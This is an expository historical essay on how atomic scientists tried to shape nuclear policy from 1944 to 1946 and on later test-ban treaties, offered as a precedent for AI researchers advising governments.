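# Atomic scientists in nuclear arms control as a precedent for AI researchers in policy

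## The scientists, the institutions and the treaties

Scientists began trying to limit nuclear weapons in 1944, before anyone had exploded one. Some had built the first bombs, and others were colleagues who joined the effort later. Over the next half-century they advised presidents in secret, lobbied Congress, talked privately with Soviet scientists and argued in newspapers and magazines. They influenced several treaties, though historians disagree about how much. Their record is relevant to the AI researchers who now advise or work for governments, because those researchers are also trying to shape policy on a technology their own field produced.

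### The bomb and the people who built it

The Manhattan Project, an American programme with British and Canadian partners, made the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The physicist Frank von Hippel describes its main sites in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). At Los Alamos in New Mexico, J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bombs. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed the reactors that produced plutonium, and a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium.

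Many of the physicists were refugees from Europe who joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. In 1944 American intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat then left on moral grounds. The rest carried on, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two of their bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Guilt was one reason the atomic scientists campaigned for peace. Oppenheimer said afterwards that physicists "have known sin". Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command, quoted the line in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) and traced the campaigning to guilt over the bomb's use and a sincere wish to find a way out of the arms race. The scientists also felt responsible partly because they thought they could foresee what politicians could not.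 They had had months to think about the bomb while almost nobody else knew of it, and many had concluded that an arms race with the Soviet Union would come next. According to Lisbeth Gronlund's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (2023), Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued repeatedly that the United States should use its short monopoly to brief the Soviets and propose a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

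The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and releases far more energy. The energy of a nuclear explosion, called its yield, is expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), the official American handbook, puts the fission bombs of 1950 in the range of kilotons (thousands of tons) and hydrogen bombs in the range of megatons (millions of tons). The largest American test, "Bravo" in 1954, yielded fifteen megatons. Burr and Montford equate that to about a thousand Hiroshima bombs in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Several scientists who had built fission bombs without much protest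 objected to a weapon of that size.

### What a test is for

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Los Alamos Nuclear Test Program*, a brochure from the years of underground testing, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear test. Performance tests show whether a design works as its makers predicted. Effects tests expose parts of missiles and warheads to the radiation of a real explosion to find out whether they would survive one.

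The laboratory ran performance tests because no computer program could fully simulate a nuclear explosion. Crews lowered the device and a rack of detectors down a drilled hole, typically 600 to 2,200 feet deep, and packed the hole with gravel, sand and epoxy to keep the radioactive gas in. The detectors sent their readings up cables to trailers on the surface. After the explosion, a team drilled back into the cavity for samples, and physicists compared the results with their calculations.

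A test ban therefore also slows weapon design. A state can still make a crude fission bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Relying on an untested design is much riskier for a state that wants a new hydrogen bomb or a warhead small enough for a missile. Whether old weapons need testing is a separate dispute that became important in the 1990s. Los Alamos called tests a final check on reliability, but *Nuclear Testing*, a tutorial from the American nuclear-risk non-profit NTI, notes that the United States never exploded weapons to build statistical confidence in its stockpile.

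### Why the test ban came first

More ambitious plans had failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have had an international body control and inspect atomic energy everywhere, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A chronology in Time lists the later attempts. When Britain, France and the United States proposed regulating armaments in 1951, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vishinsky told the United Nations, "I laughed all night." In 1955 President Eisenhower suggested "open skies" inspection, and the Soviet Union rejected that too.

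A test ban was a more modest goal, since no country would have to give up weapons it already had or open its factories to foreigners. It also had public support because of fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion in the air scatters over great distances. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, by Burr and Montford's count. Fallout from the Bravo test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear research and weapons production from 1947, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. Few people outside science could judge such a denial, which gave independent scientists an opportunity to weigh in.

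The remaining attraction was that outsiders could largely check compliance from a distance. Fallout reveals an explosion in the atmosphere. An underground explosion may leave only what an American participant in the talks, in an ADST oral history (2016), called "a wiggle on the seismograph", which an earthquake also produces. The Americans therefore wanted on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors would visit places where instruments had recorded a suspicious event. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators of 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

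The problem has continued since the Cold War. Earlier in 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and nobody can demand an inspection because the treaty that provides for one is not in force.

### Four organisations and four treaties

Young veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in late 1945 to press their views on Congress and the public. It first campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy.

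The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was a White House panel of mostly outside scientists. President Eisenhower raised its status in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Nixon abolished it in 1973.

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who hold security clearances and choose their own members. Most of its early members were physicists. It has written studies for the US government since 1960, including one in 1995 on the test ban.

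The Pugwash conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first one was held in 1957. Scientists from both Cold War blocs attended as individuals. Gronlund calls the conferences the first modern Track II meetings, which are unofficial talks between people from rival states who can reach their governments but do not represent them.

Members of these four bodies, and many scientists who belonged to none of them, tried to shape the following agreements.

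| Treaty | Signed | Main terms | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water; allows them underground | In force; China and France never signed | JFK Library, Gronlund |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Strictly limited defences against long-range missiles; after a 1974 protocol, one site and 100 interceptors for each side | Defunct; the United States left in 2002 | von Hippel, Gronlund |
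| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Caps American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 | Gronlund |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions | Not in force, but widely observed | Arms Control Association |

The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It still lacks ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. President Trump announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume. Eleven months later it had not, and North Korea remained the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

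### Insiders, outsiders and security clearances

Wolk saw scientists entering politics either as advisers the government had asked for help or as lobbyists for a cause. Insiders, in this sense, advise officials in confidence, while outsiders pressure them through the public, the media or the legislature. Pugwash fits neither description well. A thesis on the scientists' dissent, *Containing science*, treats informal diplomacy as a separate route, with Eugene Rabinowitch, the founding editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as its example.

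In practice, insiders differed from outsiders in having a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. Scientists needed one to read the intelligence on Soviet weapons or attend the meetings where officials discussed American weapons. A clearance also let them reach the people who made decisions, but they had to keep quiet about much of what they discussed. Outsiders could speak freely, but officials could always reply that the outsiders would think differently if they had seen the secret evidence.

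The government can withdraw the security clearances it grants. In 1954 the AEC revoked that of Oppenheimer, one of the country's best-known scientists, which ended his advisory career and showed other advisers what they could lose. Some scientists still moved between advising the government and publicly criticising its policies. Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and Richard Garwin, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, were both senior government advisers when they attacked the official case for missile defence in a 1968 *Scientific American* article.

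### Gilpin's three schools

The scientists already disagreed about their aims by 1945. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, still provides the standard classification of their positions. Two of its labels refer to containment, the American policy of holding Soviet power within its existing limits.

The control school put international control of nuclear weapons ahead of everything else. Its most famous member was the chemist Linus Pauling. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an essay on Gilpin's book, traces the school to the Franck Report of June 1945, in which Chicago scientists argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Federation of American Scientists published the essay, which Charles Ferguson wrote while he was its president.

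Oppenheimer, and later Bethe, belonged to the finite containment school. They reluctantly accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, but they resisted building ever larger ones and kept looking for an agreement. Ferguson sees no sharp line between this school and the control school, since a person could support both building bombs and negotiating about them.

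Edward Teller, the physicist most closely tied to the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, supported infinite containment. They thought arms control would work only in a completely open world. They believed that the arms race was unavoidable until the political conflict with the Soviet Union ended, and that the United States should stay ahead in it.

Bethe and Teller's argument over the test ban shows what divided the schools. Around 1960 the physicist Albert Latter worked out that a state could muffle a small explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Wolk reports that scientists on both sides accepted the theory. Bethe, who had taken part in talks with Soviet scientists in Geneva, doubted that the Soviet Union would negotiate a treaty just to cheat on it, and thought the political gain was worth the risk. Teller thought a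 treaty that nobody could police would make American security depend on Soviet honesty. They disagreed about Soviet intentions and how much risk to run, so more seismology would not have settled the argument.

Gilpin concluded that nobody can, in practice, separate technical analysis from political choice. An adviser speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen, and both the adviser and the official should recognize this. Robert Levine, in *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review from November 1962, agreed and applied the point to Gilpin himself, whose own view of the test ban was plainly closer to Teller's, though he had not said so. The three categories also overlap. Teller and Leo Szilard, a physicist who campaigned for disarmament, disagreed sharply on most questions, but both believed that mutual deterrence was bound to fail.

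The split made it harder for scientists who wanted restraint to influence policy, because an official who disliked one physicist's advice could usually find another physicist who disagreed with it. *Containing science* argues that when scientists raised technical objections to a weapon, the government responded by promoting the equally technical arguments of scientists who favoured it.

### Judging what the scientists achieved

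Scientists' support for a treaty is weak evidence that they brought it about. To judge an episode, one has to know what they asked for, what governments granted (often something different), who else was pressing for the same result, and what would probably have happened if the scientists had not got involved. Their counterfactual influence, meaning the difference they made compared with that alternative, is the hardest part to establish and the only part that shows whether they changed the outcome.

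Campaigners had asked for an end to nuclear testing, but the treaty of 1963 stopped most fallout while allowing underground tests to continue. Burr and Montford conclude that it even helped the arms race along by making those tests routine. The documents in their collection show that the American government was also under considerable pressure from allies, from world opinion and from fear that China and others would soon have the bomb. Kennedy had favoured a ban since 1956. This doesn't prove that the scientists were superfluous, since their publications did much to shape world opinion on fallout, but their share in the outcome has to be argued for case by case.

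Scholars disagree sharply about how much influence the scientists had. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) says an American community of experts "played a key role" in creating nuclear arms control. *Containing science* instead describes the "consistent defeat" of scientists' dissent and holds that the Cold War ended on terms that had nothing to do with them. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. The scientists failed to achieve disarmament, but their ideas appear throughout governments' thinking about arms control.

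Participants wrote many of the sources, which therefore also need to be read with caution. Gronlund, who co-wrote a report on the scientists' boycott of missile-defence research in 1986, credits a few physicists, including von Hippel, with rescuing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Von Hippel's history includes a conversation in Copenhagen in which a Soviet colleague put a key proposal to him. In an anniversary issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (2016), Jeremy Stone recounts his own thirty years leading the organisation. These people know things that no outsider could, but they also have good reason to remember the occasions when someone listened to them. The sources also contain factual errors. Ferguson's essay, for example, gives the Franck Report seventy signatories when it had seven, probably through confusion with a petition that Szilard and 68 others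 signed a month later.

The other side's accounts have the same weakness. Teller wrote his own book, and Wolk worked for the command that would have dropped the bombs. Declassified papers help check all of these accounts, but officials tend to write down the reasons they want on file. Advice that a scientist gave in person may have left no written record.

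## Warnings from inside the Manhattan Project, 1944-45

About a year before the first bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the case for arms control to Churchill and Roosevelt. Bohr had explained the structure of the atom and was almost as famous as Einstein. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British told him about the bomb project and brought him to America, where he visited Los Alamos. By early 1944 he was thinking mainly about what would happen after the war.

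### Bohr's argument

*J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023) contains a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer went through Bohr's reasoning. In *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr quoted at length from his wartime memoranda.

In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) reminded the prime minister that scientists everywhere had understood the principles of fission before the war. He expected production to get easier, so that any large industrial state could eventually make bombs, and he doubted that the alliance with the Soviet Union would outlast the war. He concluded that the American and British lead would be short and would end in an arms race. In July 1944 he wrote that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

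Preventing a nuclear arms race would take international controls, and Bohr thought these would work only if states opened their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another. He knew this was a lot to ask of the Soviet government, so he cared a great deal about timing. The Americans and British could present the matter as friendly advice if they consulted Moscow while it was still an ally and the bomb did not yet exist. Once they had the weapon, the same offer would look like "an attempt at coercion".

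The governments could have opened talks without revealing much. Bohr suggested that they begin by asking one another only how they would respond if the physics everyone already knew about turned out to work. He thought they could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede. Scientists who had known each other before the war might help prepare for the talks.

### The meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

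*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) shows from British archives that senior officials were coaching Bohr, whom historians have usually described as a lone idealist. The most important of these officials was Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who ran the British side of the bomb project and had once studied the chemistry of uranium. In March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world would have either international control or a nuclear arms race, and asked him to brief the War Cabinet and the Chiefs of Staff. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin, and turned Anderson down again in April.

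Anderson's group then tried to use Bohr's prestige to persuade Churchill. The South African leader Jan Smuts and Sir Henry Dale, president of the Royal Society, wrote to Churchill on Bohr's behalf. Dale, worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper", insisted that he prepare a short summary. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, went with Bohr to the meeting on 16 May, which lasted half an hour. Churchill spent much of it talking to Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter, "but not about politics". Bohr wrote six days later, mostly about the physics and the good relations between British and American scientists, and raised the problem of control in a single cautious sentence.

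Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, at a meeting arranged by Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both men, and Bohr left encouraged. Three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In a secret memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), they rejected any move towards an international agreement and agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. In a letter that von Hippel quotes, Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Anderson and Cherwell talked Churchill out of taking action, but Bohr never regained his access to Roosevelt.

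Roosevelt probably had not followed the argument. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, saw him days after Hyde Park. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the president was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush himself had Bohr's ideas nearly backwards, thinking they involved announcing the bomb at once, threatening Germany with it and keeping the peace through Anglo-American control.

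### Why Churchill refused

Bohr's suggestion that Western and Soviet scientists might talk first particularly angered Churchill, who feared a leak. Hymans finds two deeper reasons for his reaction. Churchill thought of the bomb as a larger explosive until 22 July 1945, when he read the full report of the first test. By then he had consented to the bomb's use on Japan. He also valued the project as a step towards a permanent union with the United States, which a third partner would have spoiled. Kimball (2022), in *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*, repeats a recollection that Churchill told Bohr the new bomb made no difference to "the principles of war".

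Other historians think that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. There is some evidence for this in a draft from March 1945, where he wrote that even six months of secrecy would matter "should it come to a show-down with Russia", although he left the strongest claims about the bomb out of the version he sent. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* points out that he had written about nuclear weapons in popular articles before the war, which makes it hard to believe that he simply failed to understand. On either reading, he saw nothing to gain from telling Moscow. He also told so few colleagues about the bomb that the cabinet could not argue the point with him.

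### The Franck Report

The next attempt came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about the consequences. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes Leo Szilard's efforts to reach the president that spring. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe.

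Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. At Chicago, a group of seven chaired by James Franck, a German refugee who had worked on poison gas in the First World War, wrote a report for Stimson dated 11 June.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) considered how the United States might stay safe without a treaty and rejected each option. Secrecy would fail within a few years because foreign physicists knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first. The only defence left was to scatter the country's industry and the population of its big cities. The nuclear arms race would begin "not later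 than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

Franck's group argued that if the United States revealed the bomb by attacking Japan without warning, other countries would hardly trust it when it later proposed to abolish the weapon. The group suggested setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It did not rule out later bombing Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

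They also had an answer for readers who thought a treaty was hopeless. In that case the United States should put off even the demonstration, since rivals would work harder once they knew that a bomb was possible, and should use the time to extend its lead. The argument is mostly strategic, with little in it about the morality of killing civilians. One of its blunter sentences disappeared when army censors prepared the report for publication in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, later made it out under the ink: the group had feared that unannounced use would lead other nations to see America as "a nascent Germany". (He was not quite certain of "nascent".)

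### The Scientific Panel's answer

The report reached Stimson through Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Compton had allowed the study but disagreed with its conclusion. He belonged to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, with Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor. In his covering note, he told Stimson that the report had overlooked two considerations and that the panel would respond within days. Byers finds both considerations in the report and thinks Compton meant to weaken its effect. By then the Interim Committee had already agreed, on 1 June, that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

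The panel replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to von Hippel, the committee had asked them whether any demonstration could be as effective as bombing cities in making Japan surrender. Nobody asked them what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which had been the concern of Franck's group. They noted that some colleagues feared for future negotiations, said they were closer to those who expected military use to improve international prospects, and did not discuss the matter further.

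The panel also advised the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. Oppenheimer said in 1964 that this answered a different question from the one the panel was given. On 21 June the committee adopted a much weaker version of the idea. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, it decided that Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference in July that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. Truman did so in passing, without his own interpreter, and did not raise the question of control. Secrecy was achieving very little by then, because Soviet spies had already found out about the project. Kimball notes that Roosevelt had known this since at least September 1943.

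### The petition and the alternative of leaving

Szilard made a last attempt on 17 July, the day after the first test, with a petition to Truman that 68 colleagues at Chicago also signed. They warned that using the bomb on Japan could make the United States responsible for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard wanted scientists to put their moral opposition on record, whatever the result. He sent the petition through the Manhattan Project's chain of command, which did not deliver it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

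By the physicist Joseph Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, told a dinner party at Los Alamos in 1944 that the bomb's purpose was now to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Rotblat resigned and returned to Britain. Because the project was secret, his resignation could not start a public debate. He had far more influence later, through the Pugwash conferences. Most of his colleagues at Los Alamos were racing to finish the bomb, and Richard Feynman, another physicist there, later admitted with regret that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

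Einstein proposed a more drastic step, which was to inform leading scientists in other countries directly. Bohr refused to break the wartime security rules.

### Why the warnings failed

Bad timing and the wrong channels may explain why the scientists' warnings failed in 1945, but they don't explain why Bohr's earlier approach to Churchill failed. In 1945, Franck's group reported ten days after the committee had made its recommendation, through a director who disagreed with them, and the petition got no further than Stimson's office. Bohr approached Churchill more than a year before Hiroshima, and his access was about as good as a scientist could get, since the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the ambassador in Washington and Churchill's own science adviser all helped him.

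The case is stronger on the American side. Bohr's British helpers sent him to Roosevelt without going through Bush and his colleague James Conant, who were also worried about Russia. Bush could not share that worry with the president in September because Cherwell was in the room. Hymans accepts that Bohr might have been better received if he had briefed Conant first, but points out that Churchill insisted on keeping the matter between himself and Roosevelt.

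The alternative explanation is that no channel could have moved leaders in the middle of a war. There was great momentum towards using the bomb. In March 1945 Groves told the under secretary of war that flinching from using it would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. At least one leader also already understood the bomb's significance. Stimson told a meeting on 31 May that it was "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe", according to the diary entry that Inkstick quotes, and the next day the committee recommended using it.

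Most of the few British officials who knew about the bomb wanted to consider international control, but Churchill overruled them. Another prime minister might have pressed Roosevelt for it in 1944, so the war itself is a poor explanation for Churchill's decision. Churchill and Byrnes each wanted something from the bomb that they would have lost by sharing control of it, and secrecy kept the scientists from finding allies in the cabinet, Congress or the press who could have put pressure on the two men.

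Early talks might not have prevented the arms race. Oppenheimer admired Bohr's plan but said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that it would have worked.

### Which forecasts came true

The forecast of when the American monopoly would end was accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Stalin's own scientists had told him to expect ten to twenty years of work. Espionage helped the Soviet scientists, since Klaus Fuchs, from the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

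Franck and colleagues were less accurate on other points. They thought rivals might draw level with the United States in 1955, but the Soviet stockpile was still a small fraction of the American one that year. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was roughly that powerful. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had just entered the war against it, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet entry mattered more.

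The scientists' most important prediction, that a surprise attack would start an arms race and spoil the chances of an agreement, is the hardest to check. Stalin made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and von Hippel concludes that Bohr's concerns were correct. But Stalin had started his programme in 1943, and a successful explosion on a desert island would also have shown him that the bomb worked.

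## The scientists' lobby and the Atomic Energy Act, 1945-46

Hiroshima made the bomb public, so the scientists could now look for allies outside the government, but for two months they hardly tried. The War Department asked the associations they had formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos "to exercise the greatest possible reserve", as Szilard put it. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement, dates the end of their silence to 3 October 1945, when the department's atomic energy bill went to Congress and the scientists saw what was in it.

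### The May-Johnson bill

The bill was named after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. Two lawyers working for the War Department had written it with the Interim Committee, which had recommended using the atomic bomb on Japan. The bill would have set up a commission of part-time members and left the daily work to a full-time administrator and a deputy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the president could in some circumstances have appointed military officers to both jobs. The commission would have had sole custody of all ore deposits, plants, patents and technical information connected with producing bomb material. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* puts the penalties for breaking its security rules at ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

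Officials had long expected a largely civilian commission to take over the Manhattan Project, and the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* reports that even General Groves thought the transfer would happen soon after the war. The War Department was not proposing open military rule, but the scientists objected that soldiers could end up running a commission that was civilian only on paper, and that its secrecy rules would cover university physics.

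The scientists accepted some secrecy. Szilard and other physicists had started withholding their own papers on fission in 1940, without any pressure from the government. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that one of these papers showed graphite to be excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured it wrongly and gave up on it. But the scientists objected to moving from a voluntary wartime embargo to a permanent system backed by prison sentences. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, told Congress that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge complained that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", since it could use its security rules to hide whatever its critics needed to know.

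The scientists also connected secrecy at home with the arms race they had predicted during the war. They argued that if the United States kept its research secret, other countries would do the same, and each would have to guess what the others were building. *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists*, a commentary on one of the movement's early manifestos, calls this one of its main objections.

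Their most famous colleagues supported the bill. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly, despite some misgivings. All three had served on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel and were used to advising officials in confidence. They may have expected to correct the bill's faults later from the inside, which junior scientists at Oak Ridge could not count on doing. Relyea recounts in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* that many scientists felt betrayed because people they trusted had assured them that the bill would promote nuclear research.

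### An office in Washington

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from the bill's supporters. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". A few scientists were angry enough to talk of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*.

Most of the scientists preferred to lobby. The site associations sent representatives to Washington, and by 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered there to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had a small office, one secretary and some volunteers. Drueding counts 23 delegates at the office that November, only six of them thirty-five or older. The wartime laboratory leaders stayed away, and Lawrence discouraged scientists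 from joining any political organisation. Still, Briggle estimates in *Federation of American Scientists* that about ninety per cent of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's aims.

The delegates were unknown, but they understood a subject that almost everyone else in Washington had first heard of in August. Von Hippel says members of Congress and journalists were eager to meet them. Szilard and others briefed a caucus of representatives, and their colleagues wrote to legislators and gave statements to newspapers. The Chicago group recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, to help it fight the bill. The protests soon persuaded the House Military Affairs Committee to start revising the bill, and May conceded a second day of hearings on 18 October.

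The scientists also found allies who represented many more voters. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, a large veterans' organisation and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all supported civilian control. Some of these groups had little interest in the conditions of physics research, but they could support civilian control for their own reasons, and it was easier to explain at a meeting than the classification of neutron measurements.

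The scientists also campaigned to educate the public. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of the movement, lists their three main points, which were that the American monopoly would not last, that there was no effective defence and that an arms race would be ruinous. The Franck Report had made similar points. In December 1945 veterans of the Chicago laboratory started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to make this case. They were led by two editors, the physicist Hyman Goldsmith and Rabinowitch, who had written most of the Franck Report. The *Bulletin* was open to more than one school of thought, and the issue that printed Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) lists Edward Teller on the editorial board. From 1946 Einstein chaired an Emergency Committee that raised money for the movement.

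Inside the government, the scientists had help from the budget director, Harold Smith, and from James Newman, a lawyer at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. Newman's chief, John Snyder, sent Truman an analysis of the bill's faults, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had meanwhile delayed the bill with a procedural manoeuvre.

The scientists' influence on the outcome is clearer here than in most of the later episodes. The bill had the president's endorsement, the War Department's backing and a one-day hearing, and it would probably have passed within weeks if nobody had objected. Vandenberg and the budget director might have slowed it anyway. Vandenberg wanted a special committee of both houses to take charge of the subject, partly to protect Congress's authority. But neither of them could have produced the widespread protest that made delay politically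 acceptable, and the scientists needed only delay to give their allies in the administration time to write a different bill.

### From the McMahon bill to the Act

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. Condon served as its scientific adviser. The senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement for the May-Johnson bill.

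McMahon's bill gave control of atomic energy to five full-time civilian commissioners and put the country's atomic weapons in their custody. It separated "basic scientific information", which researchers could publish freely, from "related technical information", which the commission would restrict. The original bill represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves disliked almost all of it. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* lists his objections: weak security, too small a military role, civilian custody of the weapons, and full-time posts that he thought would put off the most eminent candidates. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 June 1946, and the House passed its own on 20 July. A conference of the two houses then removed most of the substantive House amendments, and Truman signed the Act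 on 1 August.

The scientists lost on two important points. One was their demand that the armed forces be excluded. The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee, with members from the War Department and the Navy. This gave the services a permanent role alongside the commission and softened their opposition to the bill, though the five commissioners still made the decisions.

The other loss was much more serious. The final Act dropped the distinction between basic and technical information and created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. A discovery in the field was "born classified", with no official decision needed, even if a private researcher made it with private money, and it stayed classified until the commission released it. Anyone who needed access to such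 data had to undergo an FBI investigation of their "character, association, and loyalty". For the worst offences the Act allowed life imprisonment or death. The scientists celebrated the Act even though its penalties were harsher than the ten years in prison threatened in the bill they had gone to Washington to stop.

The National WWII Museum nevertheless credits the scientists with getting the restrictions on scientific knowledge relaxed. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, and Quist's account of its drafting is more convincing. He gives two reasons for the change. Legislators had trouble separating basic science from technology. Then, early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spies seeking atomic information in Canada and the United States, when Congress was already worried that the existing espionage law was too weak. The spy scare also made it risky to object, and Drueding describes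 how opponents portrayed scientists who resisted the new secrecy clauses as potential spies. The physicists therefore had less influence over the secrecy clauses than over the rest of the Act, even though those clauses affected their work most.

The secrecy rules also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park in 1944 that the partnership would continue after the war, but few people in Washington knew this. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that the American copy of the agreement had gone missing among Roosevelt's papers after his death, and that officials were puzzled when the British referred to it. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Congress permitted limited exchanges with other countries in 1954, and full cooperation with Britain on weapons resumed only in 1958.

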